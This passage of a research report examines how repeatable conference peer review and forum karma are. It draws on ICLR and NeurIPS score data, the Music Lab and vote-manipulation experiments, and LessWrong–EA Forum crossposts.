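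Huang found no robust trend in disagreement between reviewers. In simulations with two reviewers per paper every year, disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year, but about two-thirds of the rise disappeared once Huang included withdrawn papers. With the real number of reviewers, which went from three to four in 2021, the rise was small enough to be due to chance. With only nine yearly figures, Huang could detect only a fairly steep trend. The results are also exploratory, because Huang wrote the analysis plan after fitting the models.

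Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a similar model using the scores that ICLR reviewers gave before or early in discussion, from 2023 to 2027. They then simulated a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average first-round scores, and reran the simulation with new reviewers.

| ICLR | Papers reviewed | Correlation of two first-round reviews | Correlation of two final reviews | Simulated share retained, first round |
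|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 56% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 54% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 54% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | not available | 52% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | not available | 47% |

Both studies cover the final scores of 2023 to 2025. Their noise estimates for those scores are almost identical, and neither finds a trend. The decline appears only in the first round, which Huang did not study. Scores converge during discussion, mostly because some reviewers who gave low scores raise them, so the decline is not visible in the final scores.

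The NeurIPS experiment lets us check whether first-round or final scores better predict a rerun. ICLR 2023 papers had 3.75 reviews on average. With that number and the first-round correlation of 0.27, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.58 between two committees' average scores, close to the 0.575 that NeurIPS 2021 measured for initial scores. The final-score correlation of 0.43 predicts 0.74, far above the 0.586 that NeurIPS measured after discussion. The conferences differ, so the first match may be partly luck. Still, first-round scores look like the better guide, and final scores make a filter seem more consistent than it is.

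### What the decline means

The fall from 56% to 47% happened because papers' scores moved closer together, not because reviewers disagreed more about each paper. Between 2023 and 2025, when ICLR kept the same rating scale, the variance between papers fell from 0.73 to 0.49, while the variance among reviews of the same paper fell only slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. With papers' scores closer together, the same amount of disagreement made the ranking less reliable.

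Most of the bunching came from a drop in high ratings. The share of ratings equal to 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, while the share of low ratings hardly changed. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether outstanding papers had become a smaller share of submissions or reviewers had become reluctant to give an 8.

Over half of the fall in the share retained happened between 2026 and 2027, and noisier reviewing caused little of that drop. ICLR replaced its six-level rating scale with a four-level one, and the average paper had 3.1 reviews in the 2027 data, compared with 3.9 the year before. When Arbuzov and colleagues changed only the noise in their 2026 simulation to the 2027 level, the share retained fell by less than one point. The coarser scale and fewer reviews lowered it by nearly five more points. With three reviews on a four-level scale, a fifth of all papers have an average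 score exactly at the acceptance cutoff, and the simulation breaks those ties at random. The 2027 data are from November 6, 2026, so later reviews may reduce the loss.

Withdrawals can also create a false trend. Low-scoring papers are the most likely to be withdrawn, and the scores of the remaining papers are more alike. For ICLR 2025, leaving out withdrawn papers lowers the first-round correlation from 0.22 to about 0.16, though no reviewer has changed a score. Huang showed this effect with artificial data in which reviewers were equally consistent every year. Removing a growing share of the lowest-scoring papers, up to 25%, made consistency appear to fall steeply.

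Both studies include any withdrawn papers in the records when they estimate reviewers' consistency. Huang's main simulation of decisions leaves them out because a withdrawn paper never received a decision that a second committee could reverse. This is reasonable, but it means the simulated pool changed as withdrawals grew from none in the 2017 records to a quarter of papers in 2025.

The same problem applies to votes. Karma would probably look noisier among well-known LessWrong posts than across all posts, because most of the weak ones would be missing. A fair comparison between karma and conference review needs pools of work that vary about equally in quality.

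### Low agreement is normal

Machine learning reviewers are not unusually inconsistent. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average agreement between single reviewers was 0.34 if the true level is allowed to differ between studies and 0.23 if it is assumed to be the same. The second figure is lower because that method gives more weight to large studies, which found less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies with low agreement often went unpublished, and they regard reports of high agreement as less credible. Among studies that reported Cohen's kappa, the average kappa was 0.17.

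Grant reviewers generally do no better. The review article *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists single-reviewer agreement figures of 0.19 for the sciences, 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, and 0.23 for medical research, though two other studies found higher agreement.

Choosing different reviewers may not reduce noise much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders and tested whether agreement depended on factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other. Most effects were small. At ICLR 2023, the scores of two reviewers who both felt confident correlated at 0.27, compared with 0.20 for two who did not. By 2025 the difference had shrunk to 0.20 against 0.16.

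Even co-authors disagree about their papers. In the NeurIPS 2021 survey mentioned earlier, described in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked everyone with more than one submission to rank their papers by scientific contribution just after the submission deadline. Authors' rankings conflicted with the conference's decisions about a third of the time, and co-authors' rankings conflicted with each other about as often.

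To compare that with reviewers, suppose that two judges' scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. They will then order a random pair of papers differently with probability

$$\frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

Two people choosing the better paper by coin flip would disagree on half of all pairs. The authors' disagreement on a third of pairs corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, much higher than the 0.27 for single reviewers at ICLR 2023, who would disagree on 41% of pairs. Two full committees at NeurIPS 2021, with a correlation of 0.586, would disagree on 30%. By this rough measure, two committees agree slightly more often than two authors do.

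The comparison is biased in both directions. Papers by the same people probably differ less than random submissions do, which makes them harder to rank consistently, but co-authors have usually discussed their work, which makes them more likely to agree. Only about a third of the requested rankings came back. Even so, more careful reading alone would probably not bring reviewers into agreement.

Authors also greatly overestimated their own papers' chances of acceptance. Rastogi and colleagues told them that NeurIPS had recently accepted about 21% of submissions, but their median estimate was still 70%.

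### Many quick judgements in place of a few slow ones

If much of the noise is personal, the remedy is to average more people's judgments, but full reviews take a lot of time. At three hours each, the 125,048 reviews of ICLR 2027 papers posted by early November 2026 took about 188 working years. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that restoring the previous year's number of reviews per paper would take another fifty working years and raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% by only about two percentage points.

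Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, propose getting more judgements by making each one quicker. An AI system first screens out about a fifth of submissions for poor form or basic errors. For each remaining paper, it drafts a short summary of the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence, which the authors correct and approve. One author from each submission serves as a reader. Each reader ranks sets of ten summaries, spending about six minutes on each summary, and twenty readers judge every paper. The best 30% of submissions then receive three full reviews, which check whether the paper delivers what its summary claims and help set the final ranking.

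The Spearman-Brown formula shows why this could work. The top two rows below use estimates from real reviews, and the bottom row is an invented case in which each judge knows very little.

| Correlation between two single judgements | Average of 3 | Average of 20 | Average of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 (NeurIPS 2014, from the committees' correlation) | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 0.19 (ICLR 2027, first round) | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
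| 0.05 (invented) | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Two groups of sixty independent judges who each know very little would agree with each other more than the two NeurIPS committees did in 2014. This is the best statistical argument for forum karma, since a popular post can easily have sixty voters.

In simulations with noise set to match the 2014 experiment, a rerun of the staged process retained 73% of accepted papers, compared with 50.5% for three full reviews. The staged process also took 3.4 hours of expert time per submission instead of 6. These results assume that sorting papers by their summaries is no noisier than reading them in full, which nobody has measured. However, the staged process still retained 60% when the sorting was three times as noisy, and fell to the level of three full reviews only when all the human judgements were about six times as noisy.

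The sorting stage has some precedent. At the ALMA observatory, astronomers who apply for telescope time rank each other's short proposals in sets of ten. Across more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings varied about as much as the scores expert panellists gave independently before discussion. This suggests that quick judgements need not be much worse than slow ones, at least for texts written to be short.

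Arbuzov and colleagues also tested the effect of a shared bias by adding a preference for polished presentation to the simulation of ordinary review. The share retained rose from 50.5% to 56%, but the acceptance rate for papers that truly ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% fell from 75% to 66%. The simulated summaries avoided this problem because Arbuzov and colleagues assumed that a fixed template would remove differences in presentation. A real template might instead favour ideas that are easy to summarise.

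The gain also depends on the judges being independent. In another test, everyone who read a paper in the same cycle shared part of the noise, and the staged process retained only 57% of its choices. It lost nearly three-quarters of its advantage in consistency, even though each paper still had twenty readers. Forum voters could also share noise, because they can see the running total before they vote.

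## Experiments that rerun or disturb a vote

The closest equivalent to duplicate review for a crowd is to give the same items to several separate crowds and let each build up its own running totals. Researchers have done this with pop songs. Voting on a live website can't be rerun, so there they have added single votes at random and tracked the scores afterward.

These experiments bear on two claims that are easily confused. The first is that people vote differently when they can see earlier votes, which raises or lowers scores on average. The second is that visible votes change how items rank. Only the second matters much for a filter, because if every post on a forum gained 25% more karma, readers would still see the same posts at the top.

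### Eight crowds and 48 songs

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab that offered 48 songs by bands almost nobody had heard of. Its 14,341 participants came mostly from a site for teenagers. After playing a song, they had to rate it from one to five stars and could then download it. The site randomly put a fifth of them in an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. It split the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants also saw how many times each song had been downloaded in their own world. All counts started at zero.

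Salganik and colleagues ran two versions of this experiment. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which is closer to a forum's front page.

They measured a song's success by its share $m_i$ of all the downloads in its world. Inequality is the Gini coefficient of these shares, which is 0 if all $S$ songs do equally well and close to 1 if one song takes everything:

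$$G = \frac{\frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|m_i-m_j|}{2\bar m}$$

Unpredictability is the average gap between a song's shares in two different worlds, averaged over all songs. With $W$ worlds, it is

$$U = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i}\frac{\sum_{j<k}|m_{ij}-m_{ik}|}{\binom{W}{2}}$$

There was only one independent group, so Salganik and colleagues split it in half at random 1,000 times and compared the halves.

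The first two rows of figures below come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), which lists the original results next to its model's results. The other rows were calculated for this report.

| | Exp. 1, counts hidden | Exp. 1, counts shown | Exp. 2, counts hidden | Exp. 2, counts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality (Gini) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
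| Unpredictability: gap between one song's shares in two worlds (percentage points) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.27 |
| Gap between two songs' shares in one world (percentage points) | 1.04 | 1.46 | 0.83 | 2.13 |
| Unpredictability divided by the gap between songs | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Implied rerun correlation | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

In the second experiment, a song's share of downloads typically differed between two worlds by more than half the average share, which was 2.1%. Unpredictability tripled when participants could see the download counts. People often cite this result as evidence that success is mostly luck.

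But showing the counts also more than doubled the typical gap between two songs' shares in the same world, which is $2G/48$. Relative to that gap, unpredictability rose only from 0.48 to 0.60. If the shares follow a normal distribution, the rerun correlation is 1 minus the square of this ratio, so it fell from 0.77 to 0.64. By the measure used for NeurIPS, that would lower the share retained from a little under two-thirds to 55%.

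These correlations are rough, because the shares in the second experiment are far from bell-shaped and the published figures for hidden counts have only one significant digit. They can be checked against *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, in which Salganik and Watts (2009) averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds of each experiment and found that the two sets of averages correlated at 0.93. Working backwards from that figure with the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of about 0.62 between single worlds.

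In the second experiment, each song averaged about 53 listeners per world. Crowds of that size, who could see each other's choices, ranked songs about as consistently as NeurIPS committees of three or four reviewers ranked papers in 2021, when the correlation between committees was 0.586. I wouldn't put much weight on the closeness of the two numbers, since nobody knows whether the songs varied more in quality than conference papers do.

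Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank, while the best songs varied most in market share.

### Playing a song and liking it

Krumme and colleagues found that the download counts affected which songs people chose to play, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. The effect on playing was large when the site sorted songs by popularity. Salganik and Watts report that participants then had almost a 50% chance of playing the current top song and about a 5% chance of playing one in the middle. With the songs in random order, the chances were about 20% for the top song and 7% for an average one.

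Krumme and colleagues simulated this. The chance that a listener plays a song depends on its title, position and download count, and the chance that the listener then downloads it depends only on the song's quality. They ran the simulated market for 100,000 listens, about 40 times as many as a world in the real experiment had.

Krumme and colleagues report that unpredictability fell by 99% when the counts were hidden. That looks too steep, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements and should have fallen only to about a sixth of its earlier level. When the counts were shown, unpredictability fell only from 0.012 to 0.0083, and what remained came from chance early choices that influenced later ones.

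Even so, the simulated worlds agreed more about which songs were better. As a share of the typical gap between songs, unpredictability fell from 0.55 to 0.29 because inequality rose to 0.69. Luck still had a large effect on how far ahead a hit was, but less on which songs were hits.

### Whether the better song catches up

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) makes the strongest case that visible votes rarely change rankings for long. He points out that Music Lab's measure of unpredictability tracks market share, not changes in rank. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking with the independent group's.

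The average correlation rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.78 in the later half of the first experiment, and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the second. Random samples of later downloads from the independent group had correlations of 0.79 and 0.75, though these benchmarks are somewhat too high because each sample was part of the data it was compared with. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the remaining world, a song that did poorly in the others stayed ahead of the song that came first in all of them.

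However, the later half contains only new downloads, while the running total that visitors see also includes the early ones. The total therefore corrects more slowly than the behaviour of the latest visitors.

In a harsher test, published in 2008, Salganik and Watts let the counts in two new worlds build up unaltered for a while, then reversed their order. The most popular song got the count of the least popular, the second got the count of the 47th, and so on, for 24 swapped pairs. In 20 of these pairs, the swap promoted the song that the independent group liked less.

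People downloaded the promoted songs more than they otherwise would have. But van de Rijt's reanalysis of the data found that the better song in all 20 pairs regained some of its lost ground, and in most pairs it got more downloads after the swap than its rival. Even the top song, now at the bottom of a long list, got slightly more downloads from later visitors than the worst song in one world (75 to 74) and many more in the other (99 to 58). The experiment ended before the totals could settle.

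Van de Rijt therefore ran a longer experiment, in which 5,068 online workers chose between pairs of items such as pictures, songs and policy ideas. When people saw no vote counts, 31% to 41% chose the less popular option in each of the seven pairs. He gave that option a false head start of 100 to 138 votes against 7 to 9, or about 93% of the total. The more popular option eventually overtook it in all seven pairs.

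The first 100 people to see the false counts chose the worse option about half the time, and the next 100 somewhat less often. After these 200 real votes, the worse option would still have had about two-thirds of the displayed total. A research post on a forum may never get 200 votes, so an error that more votes would eventually correct can still determine which posts people read. The false counts gave the worse option an extreme head start, and a smaller one would disappear sooner.

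People also need to see the better option. In another version of the experiment, van de Rijt showed people only the options that two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked, so an unpopular option often did not appear. In that version, the worse option locked in for two of the seven pairs.

### Adding one vote at random

On a news site where users vote on each other's comments, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the effect of a single vote. They randomly assigned more than 100,000 new comments to receive an upvote, a downvote or no vote, according to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*. Their paper, *Social Influence Bias*, reports that the added upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average.

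The free downvote had no clear effect on final scores. It attracted further downvotes, but also upvotes from users who apparently thought the comment deserved better. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that these reactions cancelled out. He and his co-authors found little sign that the free votes drew in a different kind of voter, and concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion of the comment, which is more than Krumme and colleagues found for songs.

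In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) tested how one added vote affects a Reddit post's final score. Every two minutes for several months, their program picked the newest post and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, after a random delay of up to an hour. They recorded the scores of 93,019 posts four days later and subtracted their own votes. An upvote raised the final score by 11% on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5%.

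In the same experiment on comments, a downvote lowered the average score by 37% and an upvote made no significant difference. I would give these results less weight than those for posts. Each comment had an equal chance of entering each group, so the groups should have been within a few hundred of each other, but 35,704 of the comments in the final data had received an upvote and only 28,952 had received nothing. Chance can't produce a gap that large, so either more comments were removed from some groups than from others or the assignment was not even. The three groups of posts are about the right size.

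In both trials an upvote helped, but the results for downvotes differed. Glenski and Weninger attribute the difference to how the two sites order content. The site in the 2013 trial listed comments by recency, so a comment with an unfair downvote stayed just as visible and readers could correct the vote. Reddit ranks by score, so a downvoted post sinks and fewer of the people who would have corrected the vote see it.

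This fits van de Rijt's finding that the worse option stays ahead when people don't see the better one. The comparison isn't a direct test, because the sites differed in other ways. The 2013 site let users mark each other as friends, and Reddit discourages downvoting anything except spam and off-topic material.

On Reddit, a vote cast on a post an hour late had about as much effect as an immediate one. If most of the effect comes from a post's position on the page, hiding LessWrong's scores for the first hour would do less than the proposal's supporters hope, unless the site also stopped using those early votes to rank posts.

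Neither trial shows how much votes reorder posts, because both report averages. An average rise of 11% could mean that every upvoted post gains 11%, which would leave those posts in the same order. It could also mean that one post in 100 gets twelve times the score it would have had and the other 99 gain nothing. The Reddit results fit the second case better. At least half of the posts ended with a score of 2 or less whatever Glenski and Weninger did to them, while an early upvote made a post 25% more likely to reach 2,000. A downvote did not reduce a post's chance of a very high score.

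### When a worse answer stays on top

Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, worked out how much two answers must differ in quality before popularity ranking reliably identifies the better one. They asked online workers questions with a right answer, such as the number of dots in a picture. Some workers typed their own guesses, and about 1,170 others chose between two answers shown one above the other. This second group picked the top answer 52% of the time when it had no label and 59% of the time when a label called it the most popular.

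Burghardt and colleagues fitted a model with two kinds of careless choice. A person answers at random with probability $r$. Otherwise, the person takes the top answer regardless of quality with probability $p$, or else picks whichever answer is closer to their own guess. Let $s$ be the share of people who would prefer the better answer if they judged only by their own guess. When the better answer is in second place, the chance that the next person picks it is

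$$\frac{r}{2} + (1-r)(1-p)s$$

The better answer is sure to catch up eventually only if this is more than one half, which requires

$$s > \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

Random answers cancel out, because they help both options equally. The fitted $p$ was 0.05 without the label and 0.21 with it, which puts the threshold at 53% and 63% respectively. With the label, a worse answer that gets ahead early can therefore stay ahead forever even if 60% of people would prefer the better answer on its merits. In simulations, the worse answer was sometimes still ahead after 20,000 votes, and giving it a small head start made this much more common.

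The experiment measured single choices, and the lock-in appeared only in the simulations. In Van de Rijt's seven pairs, 59% to 69% of people preferred the better option, which is near this threshold, and no pair locked in when both options were in view. But he placed the options in random order, so the popular one had no advantage of position. The two studies suggest that a number next to an item does limited harm if it doesn't affect where the item appears on the page.

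A forum also differs from both experiments in that readers can upvote two posts on the same subject instead of choosing between them. A worse post therefore reduces a better one's votes only if people read it instead of the better one.

### A coin-flip test on LessWrong

The pseudonymous writer Gwern ran a small randomised test on LessWrong, described in *LW anchoring experiment*. It began in February 2012, after another user noticed that high-scoring posts often had a first comment starting with "Upvoted". Gwern registered a second account and flipped a coin after publishing each post. On heads, Gwern used the account to comment "Upvoted" with a bland reason such as "very interesting", and on tails to comment "Downvoted" with a bland complaint. Gwern never used the account to vote on these posts. A few other frequent authors joined the experiment, and Gwern recorded each post's karma after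 30 days.

The final data cover 17 posts. The eight with a positive comment averaged 44 karma and the nine with a negative comment averaged 21. Much of that gap comes from one very popular post, which scored 120. Without it, the positive group's average drops to 33 and its median to 22, compared with a median of 19 for the negative group. A rank-based test gives a p-value of 0.11 with the popular post and 0.20 without it, so a difference this large could easily be chance.

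Gwern also fitted a model that gives a very small p-value, but it assumes that the variance of karma equals its average. In these data, the variance is about 7 times the average in one group and 29 times in the other, so the model counts ordinary differences between posts as evidence of an effect. Gwern notes that the effect would have to be "grotesquely large" to reach significance in so small a sample. Judging from the spread of these 17 scores, a test would need nearly 300 posts to have a good chance of detecting a 25% effect, like the one Muchnik and colleagues found.

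The result for the comments themselves was clearer. The empty complaints ended with an average of about −6 karma, while the empty praise stayed close to zero. Readers evidently pushed back against a negative signal they thought was undeserved, much as users in the 2013 trial corrected false downvotes.

The same 17 scores help to show that a single unlucky early vote is unlikely to greatly lower the karma of most posts. Suppose a third of posts get a stray early upvote, a third get a stray downvote and a third get neither, and that the effects are as large as on Reddit and equal for all posts. The stray votes would then account for about 1% of the variance in karma on a logarithmic scale, or about 2% with the effects from the 2013 trial. Path luck as a whole must be larger, because real posts receive many early votes, each of which can influence later ones, and the effects are probably uneven.

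### How far this carries over to an alignment forum

LessWrong's front page, like Reddit and the second Music Lab experiment, ranks partly by votes. It also favors recent posts, which limits how long a lucky start can help a post. But a post that starts badly may fall off the page before enough readers arrive to vote it back up, even if it is better than others published that day.

Salganik and Watts repeated the second Music Lab experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants. Showing the counts still made success more unequal and less predictable, but unpredictability was lower than before. Salganik and Watts suspect this is because the new participants played about twice as many songs each, so good songs were less likely to go unheard. LessWrong has far more posts on far more subjects than the Alignment Forum, so its readers have to skip most of them. The Alignment Forum's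 members are a small group with a professional interest in alignment, and they may open most of what appears there. If so, early luck should matter less on the Alignment Forum, though individual error would matter more because there are so few voters.

Expertise might also make voters harder to sway, but none of these experiments used experts judging work in their own field. Only van de Rijt's deliberately used items that are hard to tell apart. In the supplement to the Music Lab paper, Salganik and colleagues predicted that songs closer in quality would produce less inequality and more unpredictability. Research posts that have all passed some basic standard may be closer to each other in quality than songs by a random sample of amateur bands.

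The effect of weighted votes is the largest unknown. The trials on live sites added one point at a time, while an established LessWrong user can add ten with one strong vote. Some evidence suggests diminishing returns. Van de Rijt describes an earlier trial in which he and others donated to new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Projects that received four donations went on to attract about eight times as many further donations as those that received none, but only about twice as many as those that received one, and the difference between four and one could be chance. Four positive ratings on a product review did no better than one. A strong vote may therefore persuade later voters hardly more than a normal vote does. It still moves the post further up the page, which matters more if early votes influence later ones mainly through the post's position.

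Music Lab's download counts were anonymous, so the experiment left out the influence that names add. LessWrong readers know who wrote a post and can often guess who will like it. In the 2013 trial, the effect of an upvote depended on the topic and on whether the viewer regarded the comment's author as a friend or an enemy. Salganik and colleagues thought that linking the counts to people's identities could strengthen or weaken herding, depending on who was in the crowd.

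Treating votes on the same text at two sites as a natural rerun can mislead, because much of the disagreement between two audiences can come from lasting differences in taste rather than from noise. In Music Lab, average song ranks correlated at 0.93 between the first two experiments, which drew on similar people, but at only 0.52 between the second and third, which did not.

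## How repeatable karma is when the same text is voted on twice

Some authors publish the same post on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Each site has its own readers and counts karma separately. These crossposts are the closest thing alignment research has to the duplicated papers at NeurIPS, although nobody set them up as an experiment.

### Crossposts between LessWrong and the EA Forum

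Kniejski (2025), in *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, collected 189 posts from March 6 to September 29, 2025 that were shared between the EA Forum and LessWrong with the forums' crossposting feature. Kniejski sorted them into six topics and fitted a model in which a post's LessWrong karma is its EA Forum karma times a number that depends on the topic.

| Topic | Posts | LessWrong points per EA Forum point |
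|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 1.61 |
| AI safety: risks, scenarios and everything not listed below | 71 | 1.50 |
| AI safety: hiring, advice and other practical posts | 31 | 0.97 |
| AI safety: news and facts | 32 | 0.80 |
| Choosing between causes and doing the most good | 24 | 0.42 |
| Other causes, mostly animal welfare and biosecurity | 11 | 0.34 |

The expected LessWrong score for a post with 100 points on the EA Forum is about 150 if the post is on AI risk and about 34 if it is on animal welfare. Alignment research has no category of its own, so most of it presumably falls in the table's second row.

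A few very popular posts can largely determine these numbers. Fitting a line through zero is the same as averaging each post's ratio of LessWrong to EA Forum karma, weighted by the square of its EA Forum karma, so a post with 243 points counts about 24 times as much as one with 50. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced a new YouTube channel in a post that got 243 points on the EA Forum and only 54 on LessWrong, which lowers the figure for AI news. The gap between 1.61 and 1.50 at the top of the table is too small to mean much in data like these.

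### Why "59% explained" is not a rerun correlation

Kniejski reports that the model explains 59.4% of the variance in LessWrong karma, but warns that this figure makes little sense for a model of this kind. The usual measure, $R^2$, compares a model's errors with the errors from guessing the average every time. A model without an intercept is normally compared with a guess of zero:

$$R_0^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}$$

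Here $y_i$ is a post's LessWrong karma and $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction. Zero is a terrible guess for karma, which is almost always positive, so nearly any model looks good beside it. Suppose that the standard deviation of karma is $c$ times its average on both sites, and that the two scores correlate at $\rho$. A single line through zero then gets

$$R_0^2 = \left(\frac{1+\rho c^2}{1+c^2}\right)^2$$

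If the standard deviation equals the average ($c = 1$), two unrelated scores would give 25%. A figure of 59.4% could come from a correlation of 0.30 if $c$ is 0.7, 0.54 if $c$ is 1, or 0.67 if $c$ is 1.5. Kniejski's model also fitted six slopes, so the correlation across all topics would be somewhat lower than these values.

An ordinary rank correlation would avoid this problem and reduce the influence of outliers. Kniejski's post includes neither one nor the individual scores needed to calculate it. Kniejski got the data through the two sites' programming interfaces, so collecting the scores again and publishing them should not be hard.

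Even a rank correlation between scores on the two forums would not measure how closely karma would repeat if the vote were rerun, because the two audiences overlap and also differ. Many people read both forums and can vote twice. The crossposting feature also shows readers when a post has comments on the other site, so an argument that persuades people on one forum can spread to the other. Both effects make the scores agree more than they would if the audiences were independent.

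Differences in taste have the opposite effect. The table's largest multiplier is nearly five times its smallest, and most of that gap would presumably reappear if each forum voted again. If luck played no part on either site and the logarithm of EA Forum karma had a standard deviation of 1, the differences between topics would still limit the correlation between the two sites' logged scores to about 0.89. Tastes surely differ within topics too, which would lower the correlation further. In Music Lab, a change of audience reduced agreement far more than this.

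Authors also choose what to crosspost. In the EA Forum discussion *Forum + LW relationship*, a LessWrong moderator recalls that many early crossposts got little karma and seemed to make the site worse, so the developers began requiring authors to have at least 100 karma on the destination site. This requirement screens out many of the posts that LessWrong readers would have liked least. The narrower range of posts lowers the correlation, just as leaving out withdrawn papers does at ICLR.

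Some of these biases raise the correlation and others lower it, so karma could be either more or less repeatable than conference scores and still produce the 0.6 correlation between the two forums. The data are better evidence about taste, and suggest that an AI-risk post's karma depends a good deal on which of two neighbouring communities is voting.

### Reposts on Reddit and Hacker News

Reposts to a single site avoid some of the difference in taste. Users of Reddit and Hacker News, a similar site for programmers, often submit links that someone else has already submitted. In the best-known result, Eric Gilbert found that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time they appeared, according to *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a survey of research on the site.

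In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) studied 61,110 YouTube videos posted to Reddit's main video community in 2012. Users had submitted 11,297 of them more than once. Stoddard called a post popular if its score was in the top tenth for the year, which took only 23 points. Among videos that had over a million views on YouTube and became popular on Reddit, 41% had failed to become popular in at least one earlier submission.

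Voters clearly overlook some good links. But these figures cover only links that eventually succeeded, so they can't show how likely a second vote is to agree with the first. They leave out links that failed once and were never resubmitted, and they don't distinguish lucky first-try successes from deserved ones.

Hacker News limits reposts, so the stories voted on twice there are mostly ones that did badly the first time. A moderator who posts as dang explained about ten years ago that users may repost a story only if it has had no attention in about a year. The moderators also gave some overlooked stories they thought were good a second chance on the front page, to stop them from "falling through the cracks".

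Reposts also differ from the originals in ways that affect their scores. In *What's in a name?*, Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec (2013) studied 132,307 Reddit submissions of 16,736 images. Users submitted one picture, of a bear riding Abraham Lincoln, 25 times. It first did well on the fifth attempt and became a big hit on the tenth.

Lakkaraju and colleagues divided each score by the average for its community and time of day, then tested how well several models predicted held-out scores. A model using only the image and how many times it had appeared before explained about 5% of the variance. Adding which communities had already seen it, and how long ago, raised this to 48%. Their full model explained 53% without the title and 62% with it. The remaining 38% is a mixture of luck and factors the model left out.

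The 5% figure mostly reflects people not upvoting a joke they saw last week, so it does not mean that votes on Reddit are almost pure chance. Research posts might suffer less from this, but a second posting of the same alignment result would also get fewer votes from people who had read the first.

Titles made a large difference when Lakkaraju and colleagues tested them directly. They posted 85 images twice at about the same time, once with a title their model rated highly and once with one it rated poorly. After a day, the images with good titles had a total score of 10,959, compared with 3,438 for the others. Part of the gap may be due to the two copies going to different communities, and a lot of it may be due to two of the well-titled posts reaching Reddit's front page.

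Two posts of the same video in the same community, made close together in time, are closer to a true rerun. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing*, looked at such pairs among millions of Reddit posts from 2018 to 2022. When they included pairs posted four or more hours apart, the later post scored higher in about 44% of untied pairs, so posting first was only a small advantage.

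Hu and colleagues also found 1,883 pairs of posts made within half an hour of each other in which one post scored at least twice as much as the other and at least 20 points more. Large gaps therefore occur, but we can't tell how often, because there is no count of the similar pairs that ended close together. The titles in these pairs also had to differ. A language model trained on pairs of posts about the same or similar videos picked the higher-scoring post from the titles 74% of the time, so a good part of the difference is not luck. Two copies posted at once also compete for the same readers, a problem the NeurIPS comparison of two committees did not have.

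### Inferring quality from the votes

Stoddard's main study took a different approach, using the votes on a single posting to estimate how the post would have done under fair conditions. For twelve days in 2014, Stoddard recorded the votes and page position of articles on Hacker News and several Reddit communities every ten minutes. An article that gets ten votes at the bottom of the page is probably better than one that gets ten at the top, where far more people see it. The model makes this precise:

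$$v_i^t \sim \text{Poisson}\left(\exp\left(q_i + p_i^t + \beta_{\text{age}}\,\text{age}_i^t + \beta_{\text{score}}\log S_i^t\right)\right)$$

Here $v_i^t$ is the number of votes that article $i$ gets in the ten minutes after time $t$, $p_i^t$ is the effect of its position on the page, and $S_i^t$ is its current score. The quality term $q_i$ measures how readily people vote for the article after the model adjusts for position, age and visible score. Stoddard defines quality as the score an article would get if equal numbers of people saw every article and nobody saw the votes.

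The rank correlation between this estimate and the actual score was 0.80 on Hacker News. On Reddit it ranged from 0.54 in the world news community to 0.75 in one that shares interesting facts. Few mediocre articles became hits, and few of the best ended up with low scores.

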